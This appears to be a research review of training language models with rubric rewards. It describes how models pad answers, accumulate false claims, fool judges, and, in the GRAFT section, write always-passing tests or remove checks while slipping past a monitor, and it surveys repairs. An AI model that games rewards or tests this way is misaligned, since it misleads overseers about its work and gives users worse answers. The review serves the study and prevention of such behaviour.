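| A list of certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
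| Avoiding some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The biggest gain was on disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. These are probably the easiest points to earn, because the same sentence fits almost any medical answer. Specific statements made up about half the weight but improved much less, presumably because the model has to know the right fact.

Overall, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down slightly from 51.6%. On a 100-point rubric, the rise adds about 13.4 points and the fall subtracts about 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points compared with the original.

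The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or wander off the subject. HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, has a smaller imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria.

The trained model's answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training, and found that the answers came to contain more claims and more false ones. When they compared answers to the same prompt across training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to contain more false claims (0.20).

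The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01), but answers that met more of them contained more false statements because they made more claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims contains one false statement on average and an answer with 30 contains three.

It is plausible that the presence criteria caused the longer answers and that these brought more false claims, but nobody has tested this chain of causes. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. Length and rubric scores both rose over the course of training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

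A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, giving absence criteria a larger share of the weight for one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues name reweighting as a next step. Their comparison covers only a 7-billion-parameter model, and a model that knew more might write longer answers with fewer mistakes.

### Whether to trust the judges without a rubric

If the judges without rubrics are right, training made the medical model worse. But "without a rubric" is slightly misleading, because these judges had detailed instructions to mark five named qualities, count false claims and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

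The factual correctness score depended on the number of false claims, with 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. A model that tripled the length of its answers would therefore score lower even if it made errors at the same rate per claim. This could explain at least some of the 0.85 fall in factual correctness.

That may be fair, since each extra false claim can mislead a patient. But it means the study compared two sets of standards. The rubrics listed what each answer should contain and included little about errors, while the general instructions emphasized errors and length much more. A judge without a rubric may also miss that an answer leaves out an important warning.

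Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions and found smaller differences. Without rubrics, the judges preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts where neither method gave a tie, and the overall mark fell by only 0.24. Factual correctness fell by 0.42 and conciseness by 1.38.

They see the weaker result as consistent with HealthBench's better balance between presence and absence criteria. That balance could explain why the two methods disagreed less often, but not why the answers deteriorated less, because the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria. HealthBench's questions may have mattered more, since answers to them became only about 70% longer, while answers to the study's own prompts nearly tripled in length.

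No people took part in these comparisons. The nearest human evidence comes from Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, in which experts preferred the trained model's plans overall but found them less feasible. The word limit on those plans may have kept this side effect small.

The results from different kinds of judging therefore agree fairly well that rubric training made the medical answers more complete, much longer and less focused. Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader. A researcher looking for ideas might accept a few false leads in a long list, but a patient deciding whether to take a tablet probably shouldn't.

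### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical schools have argued about a similar choice for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates carry out a task at each of a series of stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Examiners can score them with a checklist, an overall rating or both.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) found in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* that overall ratings at two psychiatry stations rose with the doctors' experience, but checklist scores did not. A likely reason is that expert clinicians interview patients differently from novices, as Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) point out in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*. If each standard question is worth a point, a beginner who asks them all will score higher than an experienced doctor who soon suspects the right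 diagnosis and skips many of them.

Regehr and co-authors had reached a similar conclusion in 1998 with 53 trainee surgeons. Experts' overall ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and better reflected the surgeons' level of training. Giving the experts a checklist as well did not improve their ratings.

Two psychiatry stations are a small basis for a general rule, and later evidence is more favorable to checklists. In 2019, Wood and Pugh examined 27 stations taken by internal medicine trainees in their first four years after medical school. They found only one station where overall ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This test was much broader, but all the candidates were trainees, so it doesn't show how doctors with long experience would score on checklists.

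Studies also differ on how consistent checklist scores are. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on a standard heart ultrasound. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished between levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Its separate scores could also show a doctor what to practise. The researchers think it may have done well because it marked each item on a five-point scale, while most checklists only record whether the candidate did something.

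*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, by contrast, found that the checklist was the least reliable part of an examination taken by 144 people. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the overall ratings. The overall ratings correlated significantly with a separate knowledge test, but the checklist scores did not.

So the quality of a checklist depends heavily on how people write it, including which items they choose and how they weight them. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about both.

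In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) defend modern checklists, which group related actions into larger items and give more points for the important ones. To measure how much the weights matter, they rescored the results of about 260 final-year students at the University of Leeds with simpler weights that ignored each item's importance.

The choice of weights changed whether eight students, or 3%, met the standard or had to take further stations. Five met it only with the simple weights and three only with the original ones. The researchers estimate that these eight were about 30% of the borderline candidates. The original weights also brought the checklist scores significantly closer to the examiners' overall grades, which supports the researchers' claim that careful weighting improves a checklist.

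The rubric's weights made no difference for most students, because they were far enough from the boundary. But when a language model is trained in the usual way, any difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt affects the update, so small choices about the rubric's weights can matter even when both answers are good.

Medical schools also face the problem of adding up unlike things. A candidate can do very badly at one exam station and still get a high total by making up the points at others. Homer and colleagues note that some institutions therefore require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations as well as reach the overall pass mark.

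Because examiners often record both a checklist score and an overall grade, examination boards can also look for stations where the two disagree. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, developed measures of this gap to show when a station has a problem. The disagreement in Mahmoud and colleagues' study can likewise identify answers that someone should read, although it doesn't settle which verdict is right.

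### Quality and qualities in student work

University teachers have had a similar argument about grading essays. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, distinguishes analytic grading, in which a marker judges each criterion separately and combines the results, from holistic grading, in which the marker judges the whole work first and then gives reasons. One common analytic method, which he calls "rate-weight-sum", is almost the same calculation as a rubric reward, except that markers usually rate each criterion on a scale.

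Sadler's argument depends on the difference between the quality of a piece of work and its qualities. An essay can have many good qualities, such as clear sentences and relevant evidence, without being good as a whole. He claims that analytic and holistic grading would give different grades to many pieces of work even if markers never made a mistake, because analytic grading often misses what is special about a particular piece.

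Under the ibuprofen rubric, an answer could open with six paragraphs on the history of blood thinners and put the warning about bleeding in the last line. It would meet the criterion as fully as an answer that opens with the warning, but many readers would never get to the warning. The warning's value depends on what surrounds it, and scoring each criterion separately can't account for that unless one of the criteria covers order.

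Sadler exempts some open-ended tasks from this criticism. In some technical work, people can agree in advance that a solution should be effective, efficient and robust, and that nothing else matters. He sees no problem with using criteria there, because they cover everything that "quality" means. His distinction resembles the one between code that a program can test and a story or medical advice.

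Sadler partly acknowledges a gap in his argument. He assumes that each piece of work has a "true" appraisal that both methods are meant to approximate, but he also says there is no independent way to check a teacher's judgement. So if the two methods disagree, he can't show that the holistic grade is correct. He concludes only that grading by explicit criteria has a weaker theoretical basis than people suppose, and that holistic grading deserves more study.

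According to Sadler, universities moved towards analytic grading to make grading less arbitrary and to show students the reasons for their marks. Those are also good reasons to use a rubric with a language model.

### Essays written for a machine

Automated essay scoring takes the analytic approach to an extreme. Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 US states used such software at the time of their paper, and that it relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. A program can measure these accurately and still fail to detect that an essay makes no sense.

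Les Perelman, a critic of essay-scoring programs, worked on the BABEL Generator, a research tool that writes incoherent essays that score well. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that he pasted one of the generator's essays into MY Access!, a program for teaching writing, and that the essay scored 5.4 out of 6. MY Access! used the same scoring technology as the business school entrance test, where a machine was the second reader.

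Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which makes one of these programs, expected such essays to get unfairly high scores despite "essentially being nonsense", and worked on a way to detect them without flagging genuine students (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* replies that this solves "a problem that does not exist", because the generator was only a research tool.

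Thomas and Uminsky cite a 2018 study in which essay-scoring software gave students from mainland China higher scores than expert human readers did. The essays were long and used sophisticated words, and some students were suspected of memorising passages in advance. If so, they had found a way to do well on what the software measured without writing better essays. But the study doesn't prove this, since the software could also have overrated students who normally wrote that way.

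The same kind of software can agree well with human markers on ordinary essays. Business Insider also mentions a 2012 University of Akron study that found little difference between machine and human scores across a large number of papers. Length and vocabulary, like the teacher's count of references, can be a usable guide until people start writing to get a high score from the program.

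## Repairs to the rubric, the judge and the training

Researchers have tried to keep rubric scores in line with quality by changing the criteria, the training, and how they turn the judge's verdicts into a reward. Most of these repairs date from 2026, and there are few comparisons between them.

### Vetoes and grouped criteria

On the invented ibuprofen rubric, a long answer with a dangerous reassurance tied with a short, safe one at 0.75, because optional extras made up for the error. A veto prevents this. In *CARE* (2026), which adds criteria against known hacks, the reward is

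reward = ordinary rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × …

Each s corresponds to one of those criteria and is 1 if the answer respects it and 0 if the answer violates it. A single violation therefore reduces the reward to zero, however many points the answer earned elsewhere.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a gentler veto for image generators. If a check finds a known exploit, the method cancels any positive reward from the preference score but keeps any negative reward. Avoiding the exploit earns no extra reward, because the researchers didn't want to create a new target.

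Vetoes work only against faults that somebody has thought to list. A harsh veto can also give every answer to a prompt a score of zero. If that happens, no answer is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a less drastic method called ProRubric. A language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric puts the warning, the advice to ask a pharmacist and the false reassurance in one group worth 12 points, and the two extras in another worth 4. The short answer still scores 12/16, or 0.75, but the long one now scores 4/16, or 0.25.

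The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

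| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the ordinary sum cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the resulting model gave a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model's reply was half as long and met both.

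Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. But in medicine, giving the whole checklist a single mark did as well as ProRubric, so the benefit there seems to come from not scoring each criterion separately. In science, the single mark recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

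None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material can still raise the reward, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Putting all the criteria in one group would stop points gained in one group from making up for points lost in another. When the researchers tried this, all the answers in about two thirds of the sets received the same reward, and appropriateness was no higher.

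### Revising the criteria during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every fault that appears during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria as training goes on. The method pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. Another language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, usually about eight per prompt. The judge then scores the answers on both the old and new criteria.

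For example, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide might give points only for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that also included an irrelevant detail about solubility would still get full marks. Comparing it with a more focused answer could lead to a new criterion that penalizes such details.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers. The win rate was 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone, and 54.0% and 55.0% with two versions of the new method. After a correction for answer length, the gain was smaller: the rate was 28.0% with human-written rubrics alone, and 31.5% and 30.4% with the two versions. The model's corrected rate before this training was 28.2%, so the human-written rubrics alone brought no improvement by this measure. Adding one fixed list of general requirements to every rubric gave 30.3%,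 about the same as the weaker version of the new method.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can distort a training update. The limit is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding those criteria lowers it. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. The method also depends on differences between answers, so it can overlook a fault that they all share.

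Tian and colleagues' method, RARE, replaces criteria instead of adding them. If all eight answers to a prompt get full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer affects training, because training uses only the differences between the answers' scores. RARE replaces up to three such criteria at a time with new ones based on the remaining differences in quality between the answers. In one case, eight video scripts about a ghost all got full marks for including the requested elements. The new criterion was whether the plot made sense. One script scored zero on it because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

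The study is also the most direct test of negative criteria here, because the researchers compared replacements that rewarded a good quality to ones that penalised a flaw. The table gives average script scores over four training runs.

| Rubric during training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 72.0 |
| Replacements reward a quality | 74.0 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements penalise a flaw | 75.8 |

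Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three ratings for each pair. The majority preferred the script from the flaw-based method in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13. The other nine had no clear winner.

Revising a rubric doesn't always help. When the researchers adapted two earlier methods to the same task, both did slightly worse than fixed rubrics. RARE's gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts.

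RARE also relies on the training judge to determine when the answers have met a criterion. If the policy has learned to fool the judge on that criterion in all eight answers, RARE can retire the criterion even though none of the answers meets it. Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, revises criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving the original rubric's intended requirements.

### Attacking the rubric before training

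Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method in which a language model deliberately writes a poor answer that gets full marks. A second model confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the poor answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the new rubric keeps the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

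One rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only whether the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric caught the error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers.

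Training three small models on these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but never by more than 1.6 points. RubricArmor led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests that its advantage didn't come from padding. But the team didn't compare the training score with a stronger judge's during training, so the study is only indirect evidence that the rubrics reduce reward hacking. A model that tries a few attacks may also miss loopholes that a model in training would find over thousands of updates.

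A simpler test doesn't need an attacker. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the ordinary rubric score changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. The test therefore showed, before any training, that the rubric gave a model more reason to name extra items than to include the most important advice.

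### Giving the judge an easier job

A stronger judge gives undeserved credit less often, but it costs more. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) presents a method meant to give the judge fewer chances to make mistakes. Programs check whatever they can check reliably, and for the remaining criteria the judge receives only the material it needs. This could help when the judge misreads an answer, but not when the answer has a fault that no criterion mentions.

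### Rubric Dropout

Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves or the judge. It comes from Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, a different team from the one behind RubricArmor.

Every 20 steps, they had the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the same answers to questions outside the training data. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge fell after about step 240 while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, and the gap between the scores grew from 29 points to 44.

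A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't explain this, because that would only shift its whole curve up. The stronger judge's scores could still be misleading if it became harsher as the style of the answers changed.

With Rubric Dropout, the reward is

R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. The new part is mₖ, which is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if the method has dropped it. The method makes a new random selection at each step and always keeps at least three criteria. All 16 answers to a prompt get the same selection, because otherwise their scores wouldn't be comparable.

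Suppose one answer beats the group's average by 4 points because of a single 4-point criterion, and another does so because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

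The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after hacking had begun.

| Model parameters | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
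| 4 billion | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not remove it. In science, the largest model's score peaked near step 200 in all three runs. By step 600 it had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with about 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 with about 50%. Even the higher dropout rate left about three quarters of the decline. The peaks were similar, at 67.5%, 69.4% and 69.8%, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout.

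The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table. The team did only one training run for most settings, but did two for the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1%, no better than without dropout. In science, the largest model gained 6 to 7 points, about twice the difference between those two runs.

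Too much dropout can lower scores. At 60%, the largest model's medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the 28.2% without dropout. The researchers also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the current answers differed most. This scored 27.0%, worse than no repair, though they used a simplified version of the published method.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. One medical rubric had three criteria about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so all three disappear half the time. In the six comparisons the researchers report, models trained with Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those trained with ordinary dropout.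 But the 2.8 comes from the medical model that was trained twice with each method, and in the other pair of runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

No kind of dropout can reward a quality that the rubric leaves out. Dropout can also remove the only criterion that penalizes a dangerous error, so the error goes unpenalized at that step. The researchers suggest never dropping essential criteria but haven't tested this.

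### A stopping signal from the model itself

If a stronger judge is too expensive to use throughout training, a developer needs another way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measure calculated from the model's own probabilities.

Researchers show the current model a prompt with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate the probability the model assigns to those answers when given both the prompt and the rubric, and when given only the prompt. The gap is the average difference per token (a word or part of a word). It shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric much as it would with it. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric was meant to teach, even if the training score is still rising.

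In the four main runs, this measure followed the reference judges' score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In each run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. Larger models showed the same pattern.

An error of 100 steps can matter, though. In the medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose by almost 4 points between steps 100 and 200.

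The signal also can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges without a rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers to the final model's.

### Removing what the model learned from hacks

Developers sometimes use a monitor to look for hacks and deduct points when it finds one. This can teach a model to use hacks the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and controls where in the model the learning takes place.

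In one repair, developers add two small sets of new parameters, called "forget" and "retain", to a model and keep its original parameters fixed. Training updates both sets unless a monitor flags the answer, in which case it updates only "forget". After training, the developers delete the "forget" set.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing both a solution and the program that tests it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, or by removing the check that it had used each number only once. The monitor detected only the always-passing tests. When the researchers deducted points for those, the model stopped writing them but removed the check in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped.

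With GRAFT, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the "forget" set, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before. The model may never have learned the undetected hacks because the detectable one already earned full marks.

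GRAFT also trains the model with the "forget" set switched off, ideally on similar tasks that the model can't hack. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of six toy environments. GRAFT can fail if the model produces only hacks, because there is no good behaviour to reinforce.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where deducting points fails, and their monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules. They did not test GRAFT with rubrics or with language models as monitors. Rubric hacking may be harder to isolate, since a single answer can contain both useful advice and padding.

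### Advice for scoring with a checklist

Anyone who scores open-ended work with a checklist should also keep a separate overall judgement and never use it as a target. A teacher could read a random sample of essays without the checklist, then reread those where the impression and the score disagree. There is good evidence that checklist scores and overall judgements can disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised coverage by more than 5 points while appropriateness fell by 28, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar conflict with different judges. The evidence that the overall judgement is the better guide is weaker, because it comes mostly from language models. The judgement also becomes less independent if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose among many versions of a model.

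High-scoring work needs the closest checks, because work that benefits from a marking error is more likely to end up near the top. This selection effect applies to people as well as models, but training can make it much worse. In the training runs of Yang and colleagues, nearly all the mistakes that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, made late in training favoured the model being trained, though the imbalance may be smaller with other judges and models. The checker should also look for errors and padding that the checklist doesn't cover.

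How hard a developer optimizes a score should depend on the quality of the checklist and the judge. A rough checklist may be good enough for feedback or for choosing between a few drafts, but not for a long training run or an important exam. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, training stayed useful for longer with the strong judge than with the weak one, but those are single runs and don't establish a safe number of steps for other rubrics. In a separate set of three runs for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the ordinary sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so developers should run the first independent check very early in training.
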